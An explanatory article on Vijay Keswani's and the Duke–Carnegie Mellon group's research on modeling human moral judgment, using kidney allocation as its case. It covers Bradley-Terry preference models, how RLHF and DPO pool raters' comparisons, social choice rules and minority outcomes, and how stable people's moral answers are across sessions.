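# Vijay Keswani's case for modeling human moral judgment as a basis for aligning AI

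## Keswani, the Duke project and how moral choices become models

Vijay Keswani is a computer scientist who works on how an AI system can learn moral judgment from people. Keswani and co-authors at Duke University and Carnegie Mellon University argue that a model of someone's moral judgment should capture that person's own values, how those values depend on context, how reflection changes the person's mind, and the reasoning behind each choice. Most such models start from a record of choices, such as which of two patients a person picked. The group argues that a good model needs more than these choices.

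Keswani came to the subject from algorithmic fairness, the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people justly. Keswani's personal page lists a doctorate at Yale under Elisa Celis, papers on fair classification and on diversity in image and text summaries, and then a postdoctoral position at Duke. Keswani worked there with the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg, and with the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Hoda Heidari at Carnegie Mellon. By 2026 Keswani had moved to the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi.

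Keswani is first author of four papers from this collaboration. The earliest, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examines methods that choose each new question based on earlier answers. (Preference elicitation means asking people structured questions to build a mathematical model of their preferences.) For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about how they make kidney decisions. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's answers shift between sessions, and *Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general case for AI that reasons as its users do.

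### The program at Duke

The Duke program is older than any of these papers. Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong won a grant from the Future of Life Institute in 2015, according to *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)*, a project page from Bass Connections, which puts Duke students on research teams. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) observed that AI research had general theories of rational choice but none of moral choice, and they proposed two approaches. One was to extend game theory so that it could represent things like betrayal. The other was to describe many dilemmas by their morally relevant features, ask people which action is right, and use machine learning to train a program on the answers.

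That plan already included preference aggregation, which means combining many people's preferences into one ranking, rule or model. For example, models of different people could vote on a case. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that the result might be morally better than any single person, because individual mistakes would cancel out. This works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but not for a prejudice that most people share.

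The 2017 plan also left open whether an AI should predict human judgments or make coherent ones. It could not always do both, because people judge the same dilemma differently when its wording or its place in a sequence changes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, favored improving on human judgment. They describe a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. A donor had died in a car crash, and the surgeon had a few minutes to choose which patient would get the kidney. The surgeon was groggy, could not review the charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

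Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a model of what that surgeon would say without the ignorance, confusion and bias. Their precedent is US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall's claim that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers can test such claims by experiment. To measure ignorance, they would give survey participants different amounts of information and see whether their judgments change. To measure confusion, they would describe patients by three, six or nine features and look for features that gain influence only in the longer descriptions. For bias, they would leave out facts such as race and religion, then check whether other facts, such as a postal code, act as proxies for them.

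Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had not tried all of this, and they concede a difficulty in the test for confusion. If a feature matters more in a description with many features, the participant may have lost track, or may think the feature really does matter more alongside the others. A correction would remove an error in the first case but erase part of the participant's judgment in the second.

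The model is meant only to advise the surgeon, who picks a patient and then consults a model trained on the surgeon's own choices in hundreds of earlier cases. Agreement is a reason for more confidence, and disagreement is a reason to stop and think, or to call the ethics committee if there is time. "The doctor still has to decide," Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg write. They mention the worry that people who rely on such a tool will lose the ability to judge for themselves, and reply, rather quickly, that the danger is overblown.

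OpenAI later paid for part of the work. heise online's *Predicting moral decisions* puts the grant at one million dollars over three years, ending in 2025. According to a Duke press release quoted in eWeek, the grant was for developing algorithms that can "predict human moral judgments" where morally relevant features conflict in medicine, law and business. Sinnott-Armstrong led the project, with Schaich Borg as co-investigator.

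### Why kidneys

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg put the number of people waiting for a transplant in the United States at roughly 100,000. Donors can supply far fewer kidneys than that, so choosing one patient means another goes without. People agree only partly on how to choose, which gives researchers something to model. In the team's early surveys, nearly everyone accepted urgency, time on the waiting list and the likelihood of success as reasons in deciding who gets a kidney, and the vast majority rejected race, gender, religion and wealth. Participants split over criminal records, mental health and dependents.

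Computers already help allocate kidneys. Suppose a wife needs a kidney and her husband would give her one, but their blood types are incompatible, and a brother and sister have the same problem. If each donor is compatible with the other pair's patient, the pairs can swap donors in what is called a kidney exchange. Larger pools allow loops of three or more pairs, and finding the loops that help the most patients quickly becomes too hard to do by hand. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands use algorithms to find them.

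Designers of those algorithms cannot avoid the moral question. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, give a small example in which one pair can swap with either of two others. Either swap produces two transplants, so unless someone adds a rule, details of the software determine which patient goes without a kidney.

In *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, Conitzer (2024) thinks it is hard to separate the moral choice in kidney exchange from the computation, leaving the first to a committee and the second to a machine. The number of possible matchings grows exponentially with the size of the pool, so the committee would have to work from a shortlist, and an algorithm with no moral criteria might leave the best option off it. Conitzer lists this among seven reasons for automating moral decisions. Others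 include speed, the number of decisions, and the poor judgment of people who are tired or have a stake in the result. Kidney exchange also illustrates Conitzer's point about transparency, since outsiders can audit a fixed program by running test cases through it, and nobody can bribe it. Conitzer does not claim that the benefits outweigh the harms for any of these applications.

Aiding human judgment therefore means different things in the two settings. The surgeon hears a second opinion and can ignore it. In an exchange, the program produces the matching itself, and people exercise their judgment earlier, when they set the priorities. They could keep the right to overrule the result, but Conitzer points out that each overruling loses some of the transparency that justified the program, and he suggests requiring a supermajority of human judges to do it.

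### From choices to a formula

Freedman and colleagues carried out the whole procedure once, as a proof of concept, and it shows the standard method well.

The researchers began with features, meaning recorded facts about a case that may bear on the decision. One hundred people recruited online each named four facts about patients that a kidney policy should consider and four that it should not. Among the facts to consider, they named age 80 times, health-related behavior such as diet and drug use 53 times, general health 44 times, and dependents 18 times. The survey instructions had used age as an example, which probably raised its count. The researchers kept the top three features and gave each two values, which made eight possible patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major illness or skin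 cancer in remission.

The next step used pairwise comparisons, which show people two options and ask which should be chosen. A new group of 289 people saw all 28 pairs of the eight patients and chose who should get a single kidney in each pair. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg explain that the team uses comparisons, rather than the simpler method of asking how much each feature should count, because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at reporting how much weight each should have in a conflict.

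The third step scores each option using a linear utility model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results. In a made-up example, the weights are 0.5 for each dependent and 0.1 for each year of life the transplant would add. Patient A has one dependent and would gain 10 years, for a score of 1.5. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 20 years, for a score of 2.

- Score of A: (0.5 × 1) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.5
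- Score of B: (0.5 × 0) + (0.1 × 20) = 2.0

The last step turns scores into predictions. People do not always pick the option with the higher score, so researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two options' scores into the probability of choosing one over the other:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. A's score is 0.5 lower than B's, and 1 / (1 + e^0.5) is about 0.38, so the model predicts that A gets the kidney 38% of the time. If A had a second dependent, the scores would be equal and the prediction would be 50%. Freedman and colleagues write the formula as p_A / (p_A + p_B), where each p is a positive number representing an option's strength. The two versions are equivalent if each p is e raised to the power of that option's score.

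The researchers know the choices but not the weights, so they use a computer to search for the weights that would have made the recorded choices most probable.

The 38% can describe one person who wavers, or a population in which 38% of people would firmly choose A. The formula is the same for both. Freedman and colleagues fitted it to 8,092 comparisons pooled from all 289 people, so their numbers describe the group.

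The young, healthy, light-drinking patient won 94.0% of comparisons, and the old, heavy-drinking patient with a history of cancer won 6.4%. Freedman and colleagues fitted a separate strength for each of the eight patients, so the linear assumption can be checked. When these strengths are converted into scores, cancer lowers a patient's score by between 1.06 and 1.44, depending on age and drinking. In a linear model, the reduction would be the same for every patient. Adding up the effects of the three features is therefore a fair approximation for this group, but it is impossible to tell from the pooled figures whether any one participant reasoned that way.

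Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg doubted that individuals make moral judgments by adding and subtracting fixed weights. They mocked the idea of subtracting four kilograms of blame from five kilograms of dependents. They suggested that many people would count a patient's children as a reason to give that patient the kidney, but would count them less or not at all if the patient had been convicted of child abuse. A linear model with a single fixed weight per dependent can't express that. More data will not remove this limit, because it comes from the model class, the set of decision rules that a learning method can represent. A modeler can add a term for the combination of children and conviction, but has to think of it first.

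Freedman and colleagues then used the fitted strengths to choose between matchings. Their program first finds the largest number of transplants that a pool allows, then picks the matching of that size whose patients have the highest total strength. Public judgment therefore only breaks ties and cannot reduce the number of transplants. Yet in the undergraduate thesis that led to the project, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, Freedman (2017) wrote that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. Survey respondents had never been asked to weigh the number of patients against the kind of patient, so the 2020 team declined to let the strengths decide such cases.

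Even tie-breaking had large effects. In simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62% of each kind of patient. The adjusted one matched about as many people overall, but it matched the most favored kind nearly twice as often as the least favored. Almost all of the change affected pairs with hard-to-match blood types. When the researchers replaced the fitted strengths with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the results barely changed. A model used to break ties only has to rank patients correctly. The surgeon's adviser has a harder task because it must reproduce one person's judgment in unfamiliar cases.

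### Comparisons of AI outputs

AI developers apply the same idea to text. A person compares two answers to the same request, both written by a language model, and picks the better one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Paul Christiano and colleagues brought to deep learning in 2017, trains an AI to produce outputs that score highly on a model of human ratings. Engineers first fit this reward model, a neural network that gives each answer a score. They usually use the Bradley-Terry formula, so that the differences between scores match the recorded picks as well as possible. An answer that scores 1.5 has the same 38% chance of being picked over one that scores 2.0 as patient A had. The engineers then adjust the language model by trial and error until its answers get high scores, normally with a penalty for moving too far from the version they started with.

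Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each answer by how much more probable the answer is under the language model being trained than under the starting version (strictly, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, times a constant). The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other, and training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

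Neither method needs a list of features. A neural network can represent far more rules than a linear model can, including exceptions like the one about child abuse, but it has no short table of weights to inspect. The data are still only people's choices. Keswani and colleagues grant that asking only for choices has practical advantages, because it keeps the task easy and lets researchers collect very large numbers of answers.

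Suppose one participant favors the 30-year-old because a young patient will get more years out of the kidney, and another because a 70-year-old has already had a long life. They can give the same answers to all 28 questions that Freedman and colleagues asked. They would disagree about a 30-year-old with only a few years to live, but none of the eight patients fits that description.

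## How people's moral reasoning differs, and what is lost when it is pooled

To find out people's reasons, researchers have to ask for them, as Keswani and colleagues did in their 2025 study. Between January and July 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the US public online, recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies research participants.

Each participant imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. The interviewer asked which facts about patients should count, then presented three pairwise comparisons, and the participant explained each choice aloud. The patients had six features: years of life gained, dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. A short program built the first comparison from two features that the participant had just called relevant, with one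 favoring each patient and everything else equal. The other two comparisons, which were the same for everyone, came from an earlier study by the group in which many people had changed their answers when they saw the same questions again. Participants disagreed on both, with 14 of the 20 choosing patient A in one and 12 in the other.

### Same features, different reasons

Most participants combined several values. Many wanted the kidney to go to whoever would gain the most from it, and others to whoever needed it most urgently. Some thought of the people around the patient, such as children who might lose a parent. Some asked whether a patient would look after the new kidney, while others held past conduct, such as heavy drinking or a violent crime, against a patient. Several hesitated out of concern for fairness because, for example, obesity might result from genes or poverty, and counting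 dependents would disadvantage people without children.

A participant's reason for using a feature affects how a model should represent it. Most participants thought that time on the waiting list should count. For some this was a matter of fairness, and whoever had waited longest should go first. Others saw it as a measure of time spent on dialysis, the treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. The interviewers had told participants that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, and four participants gave weight to a wait only if it fell in that range. (The cutoff came from the briefing, so other figures might have produced another cutoff.)

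Half of the participants used a threshold or transformed a feature in some other way. Three considered whether someone had dependents, but not how many. One of them thought the suffering would be enormous whether one child lost a parent or two did. This participant also dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time as too small, and based the decision on a five-year difference in life gained.

The importance of one feature could also depend on another. Two participants said a patient's children should count only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough to make that likely. Another gave waiting time more weight in the last comparison than in the one before, because the patients differed less on the other features.

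When important features favored different patients, eight participants decided by a single prominent feature, and four gave each patient points. People who used the same method could still disagree. In the last comparison, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant was torn and chose B based on life years. Another felt that the pros and cons canceled out and chose A based on waiting time. A third also chose A, because ten years could be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult."

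When a participant is torn between two options, their choice may reveal little about their priorities. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) warns that forced choices can distort what a program learns if people resolve their indecision in a way the assumed model does not allow for.

Thirteen of the 20 participants thought that AI could be useful in these decisions, and 17 urged caution. Some suspected that being parents made them favor patients with children, and hoped that an AI would be more impartial. Others feared that it would lack empathy.

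With 20 participants, Keswani and colleagues can show that these ways of reasoning exist but not how common they are. The group leaned liberal on social questions, 13 were women, and each person judged only three pairs of imaginary patients. People's accounts of their reasoning may also differ from how they decide.

One result favors the linear model. At the end, the interviewer described five ways of deciding, including following your gut and using a string of if-then rules. Most participants said the closest match was giving each feature a priority weight and adding or comparing the weights. They could say which features weighed more, but not by how much. The researchers put more trust in the reasons people gave while choosing, which included thresholds and exceptions. Still, a person may think in weights most of the time and use a threshold occasionally.

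### Why no set of weights fits

Consider a person who cares only whether a patient has any dependents, and who values this more than three extra years of life. This person answers two questions:

| Dependents of A | Dependents of B | Life years gained | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | B gains 3 more | A |
| 2 | 1 | B gains 3 more | B |

Both choices follow from the same rule. In the second question both patients have dependents, so only the life years are left to decide.

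A linear utility model cannot reproduce this. In both questions A has one more dependent and B gains three more years, so A's score minus B's score is the same:

(weight of one dependent) − 3 × (weight of one life year)

The first choice requires this number to be above zero and the second requires it to be below zero, so no weights can fit both. The Bradley-Terry formula does not help, because it gives equal probabilities for equal differences in score. If the model has only these two answers to fit, its best prediction is 50% for each. The person then appears to choose at random, even though they are following a strict rule.

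As with the exception for child abuse, asking more questions would not help. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who decide by a short tree of yes-or-no questions, and fitted linear models to their answers. The error rate stayed relatively high even when the program picked the most informative questions it could find.

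If a modeler knew that someone cared only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, they could fix the model by recording dependents as 1 for some and 0 for none. But this would misrepresent anyone who thinks each dependent matters. In the interviews, one participant counted an extra dependent in a patient's favor, while another dismissed the difference between one dependent and two. Keswani and colleagues therefore argue for modeling people individually, allowing both the form of the rule and its weights to vary from person to person.

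*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from survey data. For one participant, the difference between no dependents and one mattered far more than the difference between one and two. A model that can transform each feature before adding them together predicted 78% of this person's choices, and a linear model predicted 76%. Averaged over all participants, the two models were almost equally accurate. A linear model can therefore use the wrong rule and still predict most choices, at least for the kinds of patients in these surveys.

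Individual models also need a lot of data from each person. In their 2026 position paper, Keswani and colleagues reply that developers can start with narrow tasks, which have fewer features to learn about, and can ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. If someone says "I only care whether there are any dependents", and the statement is accurate, researchers may be able to ask that person for far fewer comparisons. Pooling everyone's answers gives a model more data, but in a later survey by Keswani and colleagues, a pooled model predicted individuals' answers less accurately than individual models did, although the pooled model was also a different type of model.

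### Combining the models

An AI that advises one surgeon can follow that surgeon's judgment. A national kidney policy has to combine the judgments of people who disagree, because only one patient can be first in line for each kidney and patients can reasonably expect the same rule to apply to all of them.

Conitzer and colleagues hoped in 2017 that pooling would cancel out individual mistakes, but it will not cancel mistakes that come from the type of model used for each person. Suppose most people care only whether a patient has any dependents. A linear model of each person will tend to give every additional dependent some weight. The combined rule will then place a patient with four dependents ahead of an otherwise identical patient with one, although most of the people whose judgments were combined see no difference between them.

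Pooling can ignore a minority's views even when every individual model is perfect. Suppose 60 people rank patients by life years gained and 40 rank them by waiting time. If all 100 vote on each pair of patients, the 60 win whenever the two groups disagree, so the policy is the same as if nobody had asked the 40.

Other rules give the 40 some influence. One averages everyone's scores, giving life years a weight of 0.6 and waiting time 0.4, with both on the same scale. The 40 then win when the gap in waiting time is more than 1.5 times the gap in life years. Another rule, random dictatorship, draws one person at random for each decision and follows that person's ranking. The figures below assume that both features are evenly spread among patients and unrelated to each other.

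| Rule | Share of disputes the 40 win |
|---|---|
| Majority vote on each pair | 0% |
| Averaged scores | 37% |
| Random dictatorship | 40% |

Averaging gives the 40 slightly less than their share, and smaller groups get an even smaller fraction of theirs. A minority of 10 would win about 7% of disputes.

In their 2023 paper *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton studied averaging, which other researchers had proposed as a way to combine people's judgments about what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. They considered a majority and a minority, each with uniform views, and found that the minority wins less than its proportionate share of disputes even if everyone answers honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups' views move apart. If people answer strategically, for example by exaggerating, there may be no stable outcome,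 and when there is one, the majority wins every dispute.

Random dictatorship draws one person at random and uses only that person's answers, so no one has a reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as the main example of a rule with this property. A drawback in kidney allocation is that which of two patients comes first could depend on the draw.

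*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) seeks a single linear ranking rule that gives proportional results over a series of decisions. Three of its five datasets concern kidney allocation. But it models each voter linearly, so a threshold like the one for dependents would be lost before the pooling starts.

### How RLHF pools its raters

In each of these schemes, someone has to pick a rule for combining judgments and can be asked to defend it. RLHF normally has no such step. Engineers fit one reward model to comparisons from many raters, without using information about who made each comparison.

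Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this procedure amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is its win rate, the average probability that a rater prefers it to an alternative. When the model fits the data as well as possible, its predicted win rate for each answer equals the actual one, since otherwise a small change in that answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda count.

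Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the exact result holds only in an idealized setting, with unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each answer any score. The kidney study by Freedman and colleagues comes very close to this setting on a small scale, so its fitted strengths had to rank the eight patients by their share of wins.

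For the 100 people in the earlier example, the Borda count gives the same result as averaging scores, and the group of 40 wins 37% of disputes. But Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the raters' judgments on each comparison to a majority verdict. This replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and the group of 60 again wins every dispute.

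A minority can lose badly under the Borda count as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The others may need this information to work out how to afford college. The comparisons record which answer each user prefers but not how much is at stake, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Giving more weight to strong preferences is also risky, and the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

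The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red first, green second and blue third, while three people rank blue first, red second and green third. Across everyone's pairwise comparisons, red wins 7 times, blue 6 and green 2, so red comes first even though three of the five people like blue best. Without green, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two.

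The outcome therefore depends on which alternatives are in the data. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways. Extra rewordings of one answer can change the scores of the others.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far RLHF can fall short of the highest possible average satisfaction. They describe its reward model as the preferences of a "mythical user" who stands in for everyone. They measure a method's shortfall by the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average the method achieves. This ratio depends on β, which is higher when people more reliably pick the option they like better. For large β, the ratio for RLHF is at least about β, and it can grow exponentially with β when training must also keep the model close to its starting version. If each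 user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a ratio below about β/2, because the comparisons do not contain enough information.

These are worst cases, and typical results may be much better. Haghtalab has since co-written a paper subtitled "RLHF is a decent utilitarian aligner" (2026), which *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites.

### Alternatives and critics

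Conitzer and another group of co-authors argued in 2024 that AI developers should use social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into group decisions. Developers would then decide openly whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant alternatives such as green in the color example, and avoid giving one person all the power. Social choice theory lets developers see which of these properties they are giving up.

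Who is asked can matter as much as the voting rule. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), an early attempt to build differing values into kidney matching, surveyed paid online workers and acknowledges that they do not represent society. Some newer methods group users or train separate models for them. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), these methods change the makeup of the electorate but do not by themselves solve the problems of aggregation.

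Keswani and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss an issue and try to agree on a policy. Members hear each other's reasons, which a survey of their choices would not record. Someone who counts every dependent could learn why another member counts only "some or none," and one of them might change their mind. But an assembly is slow, includes few people, and may still end in disagreement.

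Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov raise a more basic objection to crowdsourced moral judgments, RLHF and training an AI on a written set of principles. They argue that these methods give people who reasonably disagree no good reason to accept an AI's answer to a controversial moral question, because the methods neither show that the answer is right nor give it political legitimacy. A better voting rule would not meet this objection, since people could still ask why the raters' views should bind them.

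In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject combined preferences as the goal of alignment. They want AI systems to follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. In allocating kidneys, this could mean following agreed principles of fairness, such as a ban on favoring the wealthy, instead of a formula fitted to people's choices.

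Negotiators would probably agree quickly to count urgency and to ignore race and wealth. They might disagree about dependents and criminal records, which divided participants in the Duke team's early surveys. Leaving dependents out of the policy would favor the side that wanted them ignored. The negotiators could aggregate their views by taking a vote, agreeing on a small weight or using dependents only to break ties, as some interview participants suggested for features that raised fairness concerns.

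## Telling a considered change of mind from noise

Individual models and pooled ones both start from the answers people gave on a particular occasion. If someone would answer differently next week, it is unclear which answers the model should reproduce.

Response instability is how often a person answers the same question differently when it is asked again. Suppose a participant sees the same two patients ten times and chooses patient A eight times and patient B twice. Response stability is the share of answers that match the participant's more common choice, here 8/10 = 0.8, so response instability is 0.2. Stability cannot fall below 0.5. Someone who answered by coin toss would average about 0.62 over ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often than the other.

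This measure ignores the order of the answers. A participant who chose A eight times in a row and then B twice may have changed their mind. Another who chose B only on the third and seventh of the ten occasions was probably wavering. Both have a stability of 0.8.

### Asking the same questions again

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make the repeats harder to recognize. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

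When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals almost never changed their answers. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues report that people departed from their usual choice about 10–18% of the time. (The averages for individual pairs in the main text run from 10% to 14%.)

Slips and haste do not seem to be the main reasons people changed their answers. In the second study, participants had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers. On one pair, these averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for their usual answers. Answers were less stable when a Bradley-Terry model gave the two patients similar scores, which suggests that many changes happened on close calls. This is a problem for modeling, because close calls reveal the most about the point at which a person's preference switches from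 one patient to the other.

### A larger study

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues used a similar design with far more people. Participants completed up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, each with 60 comparisons of patients described by eight features. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and the results cover this group.

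Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. Two were lopsided, with one feature favoring one patient and seven favoring the other. Two had two features favoring each patient and the rest equal, and two had four favoring each. Average response instability ranged from 6% to 20% across the six comparisons and was lowest for the lopsided ones. With six to ten answers per person to each comparison, answering by coin toss would produce an average instability of about 34–38%.

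The researchers also measured model instability, which is how much the decision models fitted to one person's answers in different sessions disagree. They fitted a simple model to each session, had the models predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients, and compared the predictions:

Model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

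If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 50%, stability is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Identical predictions give a stability of 1. Stability was slightly lower for models from sessions further apart (a correlation of −0.12 with elapsed time).

Keswani and colleagues then split the participants into four groups at the median on each measure. For each group they tracked model entropy, which measures how evenly importance is spread across a model's features. It is 0 if one feature has all the importance and about 2.08 if all eight are equally important.

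| Answers | Models | People | Pattern across sessions | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Entropy starts low and falls | Relying more on the most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Entropy starts higher and falls | The same |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Entropy stays high | Little change, with many features in play |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Entropy is highest and weights shift | Large changes in priorities, or more random answers |

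Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate Bradley-Terry neural network for each person on 80% of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on half of everyone's pooled answers. Its error rate was only 0.05 higher for the least stable group, but it did worse than the individual networks in every group.

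Pooling may not explain all of this, because GPT-2 was also given the differences between patients as text and a smaller share of each person's answers. The gap between groups may have been smaller partly because GPT-2 predicted even the stable people less accurately.

### What noise alone could produce

Someone whose priorities never change might still choose patient A over patient B only 80% of the time. The best possible model would predict A every time and be wrong 20% of the time. The person's answers would also vary randomly between sessions, so the fitted weights would differ. Response instability, model instability and prediction error can therefore rise together without the person changing their mind.

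Models fitted to a person's answers can differ between sessions even when the answers are consistent, because several models can fit the same 60 comparisons. Boerstler and colleagues simulated people who followed one fixed rule without error. In the second study, models fitted to different simulated sessions disagreed on 11% of pairs. Models from different sessions of one real participant disagreed on 20%, and models of two different participants on 27%. The fitting could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. The rest could come from changed priorities or noisy answers. Neither study simulated a fixed rule with noisy answers to find out how much each contributes.

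Keswani and colleagues argue that response instability is more than random noise because it is associated with harder comparisons, more complex models and longer deliberation. But random noise would also produce more changed answers on close comparisons, even if a person's priorities were fixed. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a person picks the higher-scoring patient 95% of the time when the two scores differ by 3, but only 62% of the time when they differ by 0.5. Noise can also make a fitted model look more complex, because the model can fit accidental patterns and give weight to features that the person ignores.

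Some of the evidence for shifting priorities comes from how the researchers define their measures. "Model shift" adds up the squared changes in feature importance since the first session, so it can never go down. In the least stable group it correlated strongly with session number (0.74), but random variation would also make it rise. The measure used to sort people by model stability is also a sum over consecutive sessions, so it would be higher for people who completed more sessions unless the researchers adjusted for that.

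The fall in entropy in the first two groups is harder to attribute to constant noise. So is a result from the least stable group, where models trained on a single session became less accurate as more questions passed. Their error rose for three of the four training sessions, though only by a few percentage points. With fixed priorities and constant noise, accuracy should stay level. But growing carelessness could also raise the error, and people who became less erratic with practice could appear to have simplified their rule.

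Each repeated comparison appeared twice per session, which allows a more direct test. Someone who wavers should contradict themselves about as often within a session as between sessions, while someone who has changed their mind should answer consistently within each session but differently between them. A passing mood could produce the same pattern as a change of mind.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

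Changes of mind are a particular problem for active learning, which chooses each new question based on earlier answers. In their 2024 simulations, Keswani and colleagues compared two active learning methods with choosing questions at random. The simulated people scored patients with a linear model and changed its weights after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some kept only their most important feature, some went from one feature to many, and others switched to entirely new priorities.

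With five features, the better method, which tracks uncertainty about the person's preferences, soon recovered from a change in them. When people began considering only their most important feature after 10 questions, it overtook random questioning within another 10. With ten features and a later change, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse, because their earlier questions had refined estimates of priorities the person no longer held.

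The benefit of active learning also depended on the source of the noise. When the simulated person's weights were fixed and noise entered only after the two patients had been scored, the better method still beat random questions. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, active learning gave almost no advantage.

A program could give less weight to early answers if its designers knew that people were still forming their views when they gave them. But if the later answers were careless, this would favor the worse data.

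### Which judgment should count?

Suppose that on Monday a participant deciding who should get a kidney weighs dependents, waiting time and life years gained, but by Friday looks only at life years. The same choices could result if they were tired after hundreds of comparisons and had stopped reading the other features, or if seeing so many cases had convinced them that the kidney should go to whoever gains the most from it.

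Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, such as those reached through reflection, from arbitrary ones caused by fatigue or inattention. Monday's judgment is the better target if the participant was tired on Friday, but Friday's is better if they had thought the matter through by then. Sometimes neither judgment is a good target because the person has not yet formed a settled view. Researchers could then continue asking questions, or show the person their conflicting answers. People can also reconsider within one sitting, as four of the 20 interviewees in the 2025 study did.

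The 2026 data contain weak evidence for fatigue over reflection. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The groups with the most stable answers, whose models relied on few features, still rated other features as influential. This is a little surprising if they had decided that those features should not matter. But the difference between groups was borderline, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

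Existing training methods rest on an assumption about why a person's choices change. Some give more weight to recent choices, which suits a person who has reflected but would teach the AI a tired person's shortcuts. Others smooth over inconsistent answers as errors, which suits random slips but could erase a new conviction. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, cannot show which method suits a person, and that researchers must also learn why the choices changed.

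### When the AI causes the change

An AI adviser might change the judgments it is supposed to learn. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested this by showing participants random statements about their values, presented as an AI's assessment. In the first study, 91 people made ten kidney decisions, received the fake assessment and made the same ten decisions again. The assessment had no detectable effect.

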